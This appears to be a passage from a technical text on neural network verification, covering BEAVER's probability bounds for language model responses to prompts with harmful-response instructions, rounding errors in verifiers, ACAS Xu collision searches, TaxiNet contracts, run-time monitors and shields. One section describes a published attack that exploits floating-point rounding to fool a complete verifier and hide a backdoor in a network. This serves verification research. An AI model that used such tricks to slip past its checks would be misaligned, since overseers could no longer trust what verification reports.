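Some competition problems also involve language. In these, a language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the verifier analyses only the small classifier that receives them. The proof does not apply to a rephrased sentence whose numbers fall outside the verified region.

Wadhwa and colleagues prove a different kind of property for models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. They fix a single prompt, so the input region is one point, and consider all the responses the model might give. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Their program, BEAVER, explores the most probable partial responses first and applies an automatic checker to each finished response.

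Suppose responses with a total probability of 0.7 have passed the checker, others with a total of 0.2 have failed, and BEAVER has not yet explored the remaining 0.1. The probability of an acceptable response must then lie between 0.7 and 0.8. These limits are valid whenever the program stops, and further exploration can only tighten them.

The researchers call a prompt safe if the probability of an acceptable response is at least 0.9, and risky otherwise. They ran 300 prompts per test, all with added instructions meant to provoke harmful responses. For Llama-3.3-70B, the largest model, BEAVER proved 155 prompts risky and 25 safe on a test for insecure code, and left 120 undecided. On a test for toxic language, it proved 279 risky and one safe. Each prompt took about two minutes.

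That is useful mainly for proving that prompts are risky. It reveals responses that sampling would rarely produce, and on the toxicity test BEAVER proved up to 7.6 times as many prompts risky as a sampling method did with the same budget. It is much weaker as support for a safety argument. A "safe" prompt can still lead to an unacceptable response one time in ten, and responses could be no longer than 32 tokens. "Toxic" here means that another neural network gave the response a high toxicity score. Changing one word of the prompt requires a new proof.

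### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Many verifiers reason about a network as if it used exact real numbers, but processors round the result of almost every operation. Usually the effect is tiny. It can be decisive, though, as a network with one ReLU unit shows:

y = max(0, x + 16,777,216) − 16,777,216

With exact arithmetic, y = x for every x from 0 to 1, so the property "y is at least 0.5 whenever x is between 0.5 and 1" is true and easy to prove. In the common 32-bit format, however, the next number that can be represented after 16,777,216 is 16,777,218. When the network runs, the processor therefore rounds the sum down to 16,777,216 and the output is 0, so the property is false for every x between 0.5 and 1.

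Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues published an attack of this sort in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021). They used rounding errors to build networks whose actual robustness differed radically from what a leading complete verifier had calculated. They could also insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that an attacker can trigger, into any network without the verifier detecting it. Making very small changes to the weights stopped this attack, but they expected others to be possible.

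The more general repair is to include rounding in the proof. The verifier rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and widens both to allow for the rounding in the network itself. PyRAT's developers say that, on an ordinary processor, it is sound for floating-point arithmetic, the rounded arithmetic that processors use. Engineers can also prove a stronger property than they need. If rounding can change the output by at most 0.0001, a proof that y is at least 0.5001 in exact arithmetic guarantees that the computed y is at least 0.5.

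Even then, the proof has to hold for the arithmetic of the processor that runs the network. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different result, so when an output is very close to the limit, the property may hold on one processor and fail on another. To allow for this, the competition organisers used to accept counterexamples that violated the constraints by a small amount, which meant that a proof and a counterexample for the same property could both count as correct. Since 2026, the input must meet the specification exactly, and the organisers compute the output on a fixed version of standard software. If the output is within 0.0001 of violating the property, the tool that reported the counterexample still gets its points, but tools that reported a proof are not penalised. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise, because the fixed software also rounds.

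### Why local robustness is not enough

Suppose these problems are solved, and a verifier has proved a pedestrian detector robust around 10,000 test images. The proofs cover only those images and their neighbourhoods, and a car in service will almost never encounter an image that falls within them. When the camera moves slightly, the edge of a dark coat against a white wall shifts by a pixel, which changes some pixel values by 200 steps or more and puts the new image far outside a neighbourhood of 8 steps.

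In one competition benchmark, the networks recognise objects in a room, and the properties concern small movements of the camera, such as 0.00001 metres forwards or backwards. The best tools solved 99 of the 100 problems. But the delivery robot, at 2 metres per second, travels 0.00001 metres in five millionths of a second. Covering one metre of a straight path would take 50,000 such proofs, and they would apply only to that room, as long as nothing in it had been moved.

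If 66% of a fair sample of test images have a proof, about 66% of new images from the same source probably would too, but the estimate wouldn't show which ones. It also relies on the same assumptions about representative sampling as testing does. Engineers could instead run the verifier on each new image in service, if it were fast enough. But the new image would have no label, so a proof would show only that the network's answer is stable, not that it is correct.

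Pixel distance is also a poor measure of harmless change. At night, every pixel of a pedestrian in a dark coat might be 8 brightness steps lighter than the road behind. Darkening those pixels by 8 steps would produce a picture of an empty road. If a detector reports the pedestrian in the first picture and is robust around it with ε = 8/255, it must also report a pedestrian on the empty road. In this case, proving robustness would show that the detector is wrong about the second picture. A smaller ε avoids this problem but excludes more harmless changes, such as a slightly brighter sky.

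Researchers can describe more realistic changes by placing a second network, a generator, in front of the classifier. In one benchmark, the generator takes a picture of a handwritten digit and a few numbers that control its slant, and produces the slanted picture. The verifier analyses both networks together, so the region consists of degrees of slant instead of pixel changes. Six tools solved all 72 problems, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for 8. A similar generator for road scenes could cover changes in weather or viewpoint that no pixel distance describes well. The proof would hold for the images that the generator produces, and someone would still have to show that generated effects such as rain match real ones.

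## When a verified network still leaves the system unsafe

Verifiers have proved properties of individual outputs of the aircraft networks from *Reluplex*, but the networks are meant to keep two aircraft apart over a whole encounter. When researchers checked whole encounters, they found collisions even under ideal conditions.

### ACAS Xu and its 45 networks

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) leads the development of ACAS X, a family of collision avoidance systems for aircraft. The version for airliners advises pilots to climb or descend, and the version for unmanned aircraft, ACAS Xu, advises turns. Each relies on a table of scores calculated in advance from a probabilistic model of how aircraft move. In *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties*, Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues report that the ACAS Xu table originally needed hundreds of gigabytes,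 and developers reduced it to about 2 gigabytes by removing values where the scores varied little. Even that may be too much for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores in less than 3 megabytes.

The system has seven inputs. Five describe the encounter: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), the direction to it, its heading, its speed and the speed of the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship). The other two are the time until the aircraft lose their vertical separation, which the designers reduced to nine values, and the previous advisory, which has five possible values. Each of the 45 combinations of these two inputs has its own network. Each network takes the other five inputs and outputs a score for each of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left and weak right (turns of 1.5 degrees per second), and strong left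 and strong right (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

"Collision" here means a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other.

### What a property of one output leaves out

One property that verifiers check is that "clear of conflict" does not get the lowest score when "the intruder is directly ahead and is moving towards the ownship". It covers cases where the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, within about 3.4 degrees of dead ahead and flying almost straight at the ownship. The ownship's speed is at least 980 feet per second and the intruder's at least 960. *Reluplex* reports a proof of this property for all 42 networks tested, which took nearly eight hours in total.

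At those speeds, the aircraft approach each other at about 1,940 feet per second or more. If they are at the same height, they come within 500 feet in less than 0.7 seconds, before the network runs again. A strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 20 feet in that time. So every encounter the property covers at equal height ends in a collision, even though the property is true. Checking the property would still expose a badly trained network, but it cannot show that the aircraft stay apart.

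Whether two aircraft stay apart depends on a long series of outputs. The network runs once a second, and an encounter can last a minute or more. Each turn changes the distance, direction and relative heading that the network receives a second later. The advisory also becomes the "previous advisory", so it can determine which of the 45 networks runs next. A proof about single outputs doesn't establish that the whole series keeps the aircraft apart. *Reluplex* suggests, as a next step, checking whether the advisories prevent collisions.

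### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, carried out such a check under five favourable assumptions:

1. The intruder flies in a straight line at constant speed.
2. The ownship also keeps a constant speed, and its advisory changes only once a second.
3. Weak and strong turns are exactly 1.5 and 3 degrees per second, and "clear of conflict" means flying straight on.
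4. The sensors make no errors.
5. The ownship follows every advisory exactly and immediately.

A collision under these conditions is a fault of the system itself, since neither a bad sensor nor a slow pilot could have caused it. The same assumptions weaken a proof of safety, because real intruders turn. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) simulated encounters at equal altitude across the full range of speeds and directions. Collisions were roughly 50 to 75 times as frequent when the intruder turned steadily as when it flew straight.

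The search for collisions works as follows:

1. **Round the state.** Divide positions, speeds and headings into a grid of cells, at first 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees wide. The network receives the same representative values for every state in a cell, so its advisory is the same throughout the cell.
2. **Start from the collisions.** Cover all possible collisions with small sets of states. Only relative positions matter, so the intruder can always be at the origin, flying east. The first grid needs 4 position cells, 11 speeds for the ownship, 12 for the intruder, 240 headings, 5 last advisories and 2 kinds of vertical motion, which makes 1,267,200 sets.
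3. **Go back one second.** The turn rate is constant between advisories, so the equations of motion have an exact solution in reverse. For example, an aircraft that is heading due north after a second of strong right turn was heading 3 degrees west of north at the start of that second.
4. **Discard impossible histories.** Run the network on every cell that the earlier set of states touches. If its output is not the advisory that the path requires, the aircraft could not have come that way.
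5. **Repeat steps 3 and 4.** If no earlier states remain, no encounter leads to that collision. If the path goes back to a distance of more than 60,760 feet (10 nautical miles), where the system is not yet active, the rounded system has a complete path to a collision.
6. **Replay the path.** Simulate the encounter from its starting point with the original networks and no rounding. If the aircraft collide, the original system is unsafe. If they don't, make the grid finer and search again.

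The method only runs the network on a finite list of inputs and doesn't calculate bounds inside it, so the number and type of layers hardly matter. But the number of cells multiplies with each input dimension, which rules out camera images.

Bak and Tran prove that the rounded system is safe if the search finds no path. They also prove that repeated refinement eventually leads either to a safe rounded system or to a collision in the original one.

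### The collisions

The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks reproduced it.

In the most worrying case, the ownship was flying at 114 feet per second and the intruder was approaching from behind at 1,100. The published starting positions imply that if the ownship had flown straight, the intruder would have passed more than 4,000 feet away. For seven seconds, the advisory was "clear of conflict". Then, with the aircraft about 54,500 feet apart, it changed to "weak right" for 47 seconds, and after that to a mixture of strong and weak right turns. By the end, the ownship had turned 88.5 degrees, back into the intruder's path, and the two aircraft were 254 feet apart. Three networks produced these advisories, and verifiers had proved the head-on property for all three networks.

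In another case, the intruder flew at only 390 feet per second and the encounter lasted 159 seconds. A few seconds before the collision, the intruder passed directly behind the ownship, where the angle to the intruder, one of the network's inputs, jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. The physical situation hardly changed, but the advisory switched from "weak left" to "strong right". Bak and Tran think the jump in the angle probably caused the collision. A proof of local robustness would not have revealed the problem, because it covers only small changes in the inputs, and the two angles are numerically as far apart as possible.

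A third case may be easier to repair. A turn began as soon as the intruder came within range, but the ownship was slow and the aircraft still collided. Bak and Tran suggest that a longer range might help, though it would probably require retraining the networks.

### A proof about the rounded system

Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran restricted the ownship to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With a finer grid, they proved the rounded system safe for all intruder speeds up to 1,200 feet per second. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took about 32 minutes. The ownship's speed range is about 1,100 to 1,300 km/h, which few unmanned aircraft reach.

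The proof does not apply to the original networks. Suppose an original network switches from "clear of conflict" to a turn when the distance falls to 10,100 feet, and one grid cell runs from 10,000 to 10,500. At 10,050 feet, the original system turns. The rounded system rounds the distance to the middle of the cell, 10,250 feet, and continues straight. A second later the two systems are in different states, and their next advisories may differ as well. Bak and Tran state that the original system can be unsafe even if the rounded one is safe.

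Engineers could close this gap by putting the rounding into the aircraft, so that it flies with the system they proved safe. Bak and Tran suggest this as a possible route to certification, though it usually makes performance slightly worse. The five assumptions would remain, and the proof would still check for collisions only once a second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 feet per second each can enter and leave the 500-foot danger zone in less than half a second. Bak and Tran note that existing methods could extend the analysis to the moments between checks.

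Just below the proved range, at 964.1 feet per second, the search found a collision in the original system. The final distance was 498.5 feet, which only barely counts as a collision.

### What 150 million simulations missed

Earlier evaluations of the system used 1.5 million simulated encounters, so Bak and Tran ran batches of the same size. They ran 100 batches with the aircraft at equal height and 100 with the aircraft approaching each other vertically, drawing speeds and directions uniformly from the whole operating range.

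| | Equal height | Approaching vertically |
|---|---|---|
| Average collisions per 1.5 million simulations | 17.07 | 0.07 |
| Fastest ownship in any simulated collision | 452.3 ft/s | 343.0 ft/s |
| Fastest ownship in a collision found by backward search | 881.6 ft/s | 964.1 ft/s |

When the aircraft approached each other vertically, more than nine in ten batches would contain no collisions. A tester with one such batch could correctly conclude, by the 3/n rule, that the collision rate under these test conditions was probably below two in a million. But the tester would not know that collisions were possible, or at what speeds they occurred. The simulated collisions at equal height also included no slow intruders; the slowest flew at 927.6 feet per second.

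Backward search, by contrast, shows that a collision can happen but not how often it would. The rates in the table do not estimate real risk either, because actual traffic is not spread evenly over all speeds and directions.

Developers often judge these systems by comparing the number of simulated collisions with and without them. This is a sensible measure of overall benefit, but a system that prevents a hundred collisions and causes one will score very well. The tail chase shows why a safety argument may also need to account for the collisions a system causes.

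### The missing premise

The mistake would be to argue like this:

1. Verifiers have proved the required properties of every network.
2. Therefore, the aircraft will not collide.

The conclusion also requires the premise that the aircraft stay apart whenever all the outputs have those properties and the aircraft move as the model describes. The tail chase disproves this premise for the head-on property, because the networks had the property and the aircraft still collided. A faster or more rigorous proof that the networks have the property would therefore not help.

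A property of single outputs can support the conclusion if it carries over from one second to the next, like the loop invariant in the proof about laser distances. Engineers would need a set of states that includes every permitted starting state and no collisions. They would have to prove that, from any state in the set, the network's advisory keeps the aircraft in the set throughout the next second, including between advisories. The head-on property cannot support the conclusion because it doesn't rule out the aircraft reaching a position where a collision is unavoidable.

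### The prototype and the original table

*Reluplex* describes these networks as an early prototype. Its verifier had already found one disagreement with the table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The collisions therefore do not show that a finished ACAS Xu is unsafe, or that neural networks cannot do the job. They also don't show whether the fault came from the networks or from the table that the networks imitate. But even if better networks prevented every collision, proofs about the head-on property could not establish that they did.

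Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) took a more suitable approach to the table for airliners in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. They worked with the system's developers and began by calculating a safe region for each advisory, meaning the positions and speeds from which following the advisory prevents a collision.

Suppose both aircraft are flying level at the same height and the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. If the pilot reacts at once and accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, the aircraft reaches that rate after about 3.1 seconds, having gained 39 feet. It gains the remaining 61 of the required 100 feet in another 2.4 seconds. The advisory is safe only if the intruder takes more than about 5.6 seconds to come within 500 feet horizontally. If the aircraft approach each other at 1,000 feet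 per second, they must start more than about 6,050 feet apart.

The researchers then gave a computer-checked proof that no collision occurs if the encounter starts in a safe region and every new advisory is safe when the system issues it. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) restates this theorem and notes that all the formal models of ACAS X depend on how they define these regions. The theorem allows any number of advisories, so it provides the missing step from the safety of single outputs to the safety of the whole encounter.

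Finally, they compared the safe regions with the advice at the table's grid points. Some parts of the table were provably safe. In others, following the advice could lead to a collision, and the researchers reported these cases to the developers. The airliner table also had problems, so this work differs from the ACAS Xu work in what the researchers proved.

The model allows pilots up to five seconds to react to most advisories, but it assumes perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight. It leaves out later corrections to the table's scores, such as those for nearby ground. An advisory outside its safe region may not lead to a collision, because the system might correct it in time. *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, 2016) extended the regions to include advisories that are safe if a suitable correction follows.

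### Closed-loop verification in 2026

Most current tools work forwards from a box of initial states, calculating step by step a set that contains every state the system could reach. If that set avoids all dangerous states, the system is safe for that box and the chosen time period. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues did this for ten ACAS Xu encounters and found all ten safe, including one in which the intruder approached from behind. Each analysis covered only a small range of starting positions, so these results do not conflict with the collision in the tail chase.

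ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, compares tools for closed-loop verification. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, describe how four tools performed on 12 problems with neural network controllers. The results were almost the same as in 2025, although one tool had become much faster. Four of the problems show the range of difficulty:

| Problem | Period | Result |
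|---|---|---|
| A car keeps a safe distance when the car ahead slows down | 5 s | All four tools proved it, each in under 4 seconds |
| A quadrotor reaches a set height and stays there | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 seconds, CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| A moving cart balances a pole | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller set of starting states |
| A spacecraft stays below a speed limit while docking | 40 s | No tool settled it for all the starting states |

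In forward analysis, any overestimate at one step becomes part of the input to the next. For the docking spacecraft, simulations looked stable, but the set of reachable states that CORA calculated grew uncontrollably. The cart's controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a proof covering ten seconds of operation must include 500 steps, each with a network computation and the cart's resulting motion.

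Assumptions about when a network acts can reverse a verification result. Three tools proved that a network controls a pendulum as required when the network acts every 0.05 seconds. The fourth, immrax, found a violation when modeling the same network as acting continuously.

One of the 12 problems is a simplified version of the climb and descent advisories in ACAS X, with nine small networks. The ownship starts about 130 feet above the intruder and is descending. The tools proved that the ownship keeps more than 100 feet of vertical separation for ten seconds if it starts out descending at 19.5 feet per second, but they found violations at the two fastest rates, 25.5 and 28.5 feet per second. The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from meeting horizontally, so these violations are not collisions. No network could meet the requirement at 28.5 feet per second, because the ownship loses about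 38 feet before it stops descending even if the pilot immediately pulls up at the strongest acceleration in the model, a third of gravity.

The proofs for this problem also cover less than the original specification, which lets the pilot choose among several accelerations every second. They cover only a pilot who always picks the middle value, or one who always picks the value that brings the aircraft closer together.

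None of the controllers in the competition has more than 1,000 units or more than five hidden layers, though verifiers can handle far larger networks in isolation. The 12 problems do not include the turn advisories of ACAS Xu. In 2023, Sheikhi and Bak believed that the available tools still could not verify these advisories over the full range of speeds and positions without rounding.

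## Deriving what the network must do and guarding it in use

The aircraft networks satisfied the head-on property, but the aircraft still collided because the property was not enough to keep them apart. Engineers can avoid this mistake by starting from what the whole system must do and calculating what the network must do to achieve it.

### Contracts and their proof rule

An assume-guarantee contract states that a component guarantees one property if its surroundings satisfy another. For example, the contract of the program that finds the smallest distance assumes that the list is not empty. Vin and colleagues write a contract as a pair (A, G) of an assumption and a guarantee, and a run of the system satisfies it if A implies G. A run in which A is false therefore satisfies the contract whatever the component does.

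Suppose a system has two parts, M₁ and M₂, and must satisfy a safety property P. The simplest proof rule has two premises and a conclusion:

1. ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩
2. ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩
3. Therefore ⟨true⟩ M₁ ∥ M₂ ⟨P⟩

The first line means that any system that contains M₁ and satisfies A also satisfies P. The second means that M₂ satisfies A in any environment, since "true" imposes no condition. The symbol ∥ stands for the two parts running together. This rule only relates models to one another, unlike the formula that links a model to a real machine.

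The rule is valid for any A, but a useful A has to be strong enough to keep the system safe and weak enough for M₂ to satisfy. The head-on property met the second premise, because verifiers had proved that the networks satisfy it, but it failed the first because it was not strong enough to keep the system safe.

### The weakest assumption

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) shows how to calculate A. M₁ consists of the controller and the motion of the machine, which engineers know how to model. M₂ consists of the camera and the neural network. The researchers leave out M₂ and assume the network can output anything at any moment. They then work out which sequences of outputs keep M₁ safe.

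The result is the weakest assumption, the least demanding condition on a component that still makes the whole system safe. For every possible component M₂, the combined system satisfies the safety property P if and only if M₂ satisfies the assumption. The "only if" means the assumption includes no unnecessary requirements, so if a camera and network can violate it, the modelled system can reach an error.

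When M₁ has finitely many states, a program can find the weakest assumption in four steps:

1. Build the model of M₁ with the network's output left free, and mark every violation of P as an error.
2. Hide all events except those that M₁ and M₂ exchange.
3. Merge all histories that now look alike. If any of the merged histories ends in an error, treat the whole group as an error.
4. Remove the errors. The sequences that remain are the permitted ones.

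The answer depends on what stays visible in the second step. If the machine's true position is visible, the assumption can define which outputs are acceptable in each position. If only the network's outputs are visible, a program on board can check the assumption in service, because the check doesn't require the true position. But this version is stricter, since one sequence of outputs may fit several true positions and has to be safe in all of them, and sometimes no sequence meets that requirement.

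### TaxiNet on a three-by-three grid

Păsăreanu and colleagues applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that steers an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. Its network, TaxiNet, has 24 layers. From a camera image, it estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the line. The controller then steers left, steers right or goes straight. P consists of two safety properties:

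- The aircraft is never more than 8 metres from the centre line, so it stays on the taxiway.
- Its heading is never more than 35 degrees off the line, because it would be difficult to manoeuvre from there.

The coarsest model divides the taxiway into left, centre and right, with boundaries 2.7 metres either side of the line. It also divides headings into left, straight and right, with boundaries at about 11.7 degrees. That gives nine combinations for the true state and the same nine for the network's estimate. The aircraft starts in the centre, pointing straight, and each command has exactly one result:

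| True state | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centre, pointing straight | no change | left, pointing left | right, pointing right |
| Right, pointing right | **off the taxiway** | right, pointing straight | **turned too far** |
| Right, pointing straight | no change | centre, pointing left | **off the taxiway** |
| Centre, pointing left | left, pointing left | **turned too far** | centre, pointing straight |
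| Left, pointing left | **off the taxiway** | **turned too far** | left, pointing straight |
| Left, pointing straight | no change | **off the taxiway** | centre, pointing right |
| Centre, pointing right | right, pointing right | centre, pointing straight | **turned too far** |

Take an aircraft on the right of the taxiway, pointing right. Only a left turn is safe, and the controller turns left for just three of the nine possible estimates. This yields a requirement for the network. Whenever the aircraft is on the right and pointing right, the network must report one of these:

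- right, pointing right
- right, pointing straight
- centre, pointing right

The second and third reports are wrong, but neither endangers the modelled aircraft, because the controller responds to them in the same way as to the correct one. An ordinary accuracy test would count both as errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest using such requirements to test and train the network.

The model of M₁ has 99 states, and the weakest assumption about the network's outputs has 7. With 101 positions across the taxiway instead of three, the model grows to 92,709 states and the assumption to 301, and the calculation takes 82 seconds. The network isn't part of the calculation, so its size makes no difference.

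Each of the seven states has its own row in the table. Two of the nine combinations are impossible because the modelled aircraft can never be at the left edge pointing right or at the right edge pointing left. The same two are impossible in the finest grid, which has 3 × 101 = 303 combinations.

### What the TaxiNet proof covers

The calculation establishes the first premise of the rule, that the modelled controller and aircraft satisfy both safety properties if the network's outputs follow the assumption. The second premise, that the camera and TaxiNet follow the assumption, remains unproved. Păsăreanu and colleagues call a formal check of it "infeasible", because the network is too complex and nobody can precisely model the camera and the random conditions outside.

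Researchers have since made progress by replacing the camera with a second network that generates images. In *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) study a car that has to stop before an obstacle, using 32-by-32-pixel images. They divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells. For an existing generator of greyscale images, they proved 6,536 cells safe and found a failure in each of the other 3,464. This took 1,043 GPU hours. For their own colour generator, they have settled just over 80% of the cells. They also note that other researchers have verified a small taxiing system with 8-by-16-pixel images.

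These proofs include the perception network, which the TaxiNet proof leaves out. But they hold only for the generated images, and Akinwande and colleagues state that "no formal guarantee relates the surrogate to the camera it replaces". This reduces the second premise to a smaller question, whether the generator covers every image the camera could record.

The first premise also has a gap, because the aircraft in the proof moves on a grid. According to the table, an aircraft on the right that points straight can go straight forever. But "right" includes a position 7.9 metres from the line, and "straight" includes a heading 11 degrees to the right. A real aircraft in that state would cross the 8-metre limit after travelling about 0.5 metres (0.1/sin 11°). Dividing the taxiway into 101 positions would not remove the problem, because the three heading ranges would stay the same. To apply the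 proof to a real aircraft, engineers would need a grid model that includes every movement the aircraft can make.

### A monitor instead of a proof

Since they could not prove the second premise, Păsăreanu and colleagues propose checking it during operation with a program called a run-time monitor. The monitor steps through the seven-state assumption as the network's outputs arrive, and raises an alarm at the first output that violates the assumption. If the system then stops before the controller acts on that output, the modelled aircraft cannot leave the taxiway or turn too far. A separate program for checking probabilistic models confirmed this.

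A run-time monitor normally has no correct answers to compare a network's outputs against. This monitor can still catch wrong outputs by looking only at outputs, because the modelled aircraft starts in a known position and each command has one known result. The monitor can therefore work out the commands from the outputs and track the aircraft by dead reckoning. If the network has already caused a right turn from the centre, the aircraft must be on the right and pointing right, so any output that doesn't cause a left turn triggers the alarm.

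This is the weak point on a real taxiway. If every command had exactly the predicted result, the aircraft could follow the centre line without a camera by going straight. It needs the camera because wind, tyres and uneven ground push it off course, and after such a push the monitor would have the wrong position for the aircraft.

Engineers could add wind to the model by giving each command several possible results. The monitor would then have to allow for several possible positions. If the aircraft could be either on the left pointing left or on the right pointing right, no command would be safe in both cases, and the monitor would have to raise an alarm whatever the network reported. A second source of position data, such as satellite navigation, would avoid this, but it would also need to be reliable.

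The monitor also has a drawback, since its alarms stop the aircraft. Using 11,108 images from their industrial partner, the researchers measured how often TaxiNet confuses one state with another, and calculated the chance of an alarm. For both versions of the network they tried, the chance of at least one alarm tended to 1 as the run got longer, as expected for any imperfect network, though it rose much more slowly for the more accurate version. At a hypothetical alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 per step, the chance of at least one alarm reaches 50% after about 690 steps. At a tenth of that rate, it takes about 6,900 steps. The safety proof holds for both networks, but an aircraft that stops too often is of little use.

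A monitor can instead check whether each output looks trustworthy. Păsăreanu's slides, *Compositional Verification and Runtime Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, describe rules learned from activity inside TaxiNet that predict when it will be wrong. Of the 11,108 images, 82.1% passed the check. After a set number of failed checks, the system aborts and might hand control to the pilot. The check makes the accepted outputs more reliable on average, but unlike the seven-state monitor, it does not rule out an error, even in the model.

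### A proved fallback

An alarm helps only if it leads to a safe response. The Simplex architecture provides one by pairing an unverified, high-performance controller with a simpler one that engineers have proved safe. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the simpler controller when necessary. The high-performance controller can be a neural network of any size, because the proof does not depend on it.

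The proof concerns a set of recoverable states. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the fallback controller, starting there, keeps the system safe and inside the set from then on. The decision module has to switch to the fallback controller before the system leaves this set. A common method is to shrink the set by the furthest the system could move before the next check, and to switch when the system leaves the smaller set.

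The delivery robot's fallback is to brake fully. At its top speed of 2 metres per second, the robot needs 1 metre to stop, so it can recover as long as a stationary pedestrian is at least 1 metre away. If the decision module checks every 0.1 seconds, the robot covers at most 0.2 metres between checks. The module should therefore switch to the fallback as soon as the distance is less than 1.2 metres. At 1.2 metres or more, the robot can safely continue for another 0.1 seconds, whatever the network does.

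This argument requires three conditions:

- **The danger is observable.** The decision module has to know that the pedestrian is 1.2 metres away. If that figure comes from the pedestrian detector, the fallback depends on the network it is supposed to guard against.
- **The switch comes in time.** A pedestrian who steps out 0.8 metres ahead puts the robot outside the recoverable set at once. The analysis must include what other people can do, which here probably means a lower speed wherever someone could be hidden.
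- **The fallback is safe from every state where it may take over.** On wet ground the robot needs 2 metres to stop, so a switch at 1.2 metres comes too late.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee also requires the fallback safety controller and the decision module to execute correctly in every control cycle, and that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If all three programs share a computer and it crashes, the proved fallback fails along with the network.

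Auto GCAS, the US automatic ground collision avoidance system, fits the conditions well. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), its fallback is a fixed manoeuvre in which the aircraft rolls and pulls up. The terrain does not move, and a computer can compare the aircraft's predicted path with a terrain map without recognising anything in an image.

In traffic, the recoverable set changes constantly, which makes it harder to calculate in advance. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a design that repeatedly calculates every position the vehicle could reach in the near future and switches to the fallback if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or with another vehicle's possible positions, which requires fast computation. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*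 (2026) still names knowledge of the recoverable set as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. The fallback takes over needlessly if engineers underestimate the set and too late if they overestimate it.

### Shields and uncertain perception

A shield is a program that blocks unsafe actions and lets the learned controller choose among the rest. It intervenes less than Simplex, which takes control away from the learned controller altogether. In the TaxiNet model, every row of the table has at least one safe command, so a shield that could identify which row applies could replace each forbidden command with a permitted one, and the aircraft could continue without an alarm.

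A shield that relies on a network to identify the true state can allow for the network's errors. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, start with a shield that would be correct if the true state were known. They use labelled images to calculate a range for the probability of each network output in each true state. During operation, their program tracks every probability distribution over the true state that is consistent with those ranges, and permits an action only if its probability of being safe meets a chosen threshold under all of them.

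They give a small example with two states and an action that is safe only in state 1. The system is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. A new output then arrives, which the network gives with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the lowest possible probability of state 1 is now

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.28/0.52 ≈ 0.54

The shield permits the action if the required probability is 0.5 and blocks it if the requirement is 0.6.

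The guarantee holds only if the network's true error rates lie within the calculated ranges. If the labelled images came from the same conditions as real use, engineers can use statistics to make this as likely as they want. If fog makes the network perform worse than it did on any of those images, the true rates may fall outside the ranges, and the guarantee would then no longer apply. The method also takes a lot of computation, and Scarbro and Mangal report that the sound version works on their smaller models but not on the largest. A faster version based on sampling can handle larger models, but they do not prove it sound.

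An older approach uses only which outputs are possible in each state, not how probable they are. This is also sound, but Scarbro and Mangal show that it can block so much that the system becomes unusable. If a network can confuse any state with any other, however rarely, its output gives such a shield no information about the true state.

Learning with a shield can also change the controller itself. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, found that agents trained behind a shield remained safe after the researchers switched it off. This is an encouraging test result, but the proof covered only the agent together with the shield.

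### When there is no safe fallback

Stopping is safe for a delivery robot on a pavement, and usually for an aircraft on a taxiway, but it helps much less when a chemical reaction is producing heat. *Safe-SDL* (2026) proposes a safety framework for laboratories in which AI plans experiments and robots carry them out. A computer simulates each step before the equipment performs it and monitors the sensors during execution. If something goes wrong, the system aborts the step and rolls back. Rolling back can restore the computer's records to an earlier state, but it can't undo physical changes such as the mixing of two chemicals.

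Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reaction releases 2 kilowatts of heat at 60 °C, and twice as much for every 10 degrees above that. The cooling system removes at most 5 kilowatts, and the vessel is safe up to 90 °C. Heat production overtakes the cooling where

2 × 2^((T − 60)/10) = 5

which gives T ≈ 73 °C. Above that temperature, full cooling cannot stop the temperature from rising while there is still enough material to react. At 80 °C nothing has gone wrong yet, since the vessel can withstand another 10 degrees, but no controller can bring the reaction back.

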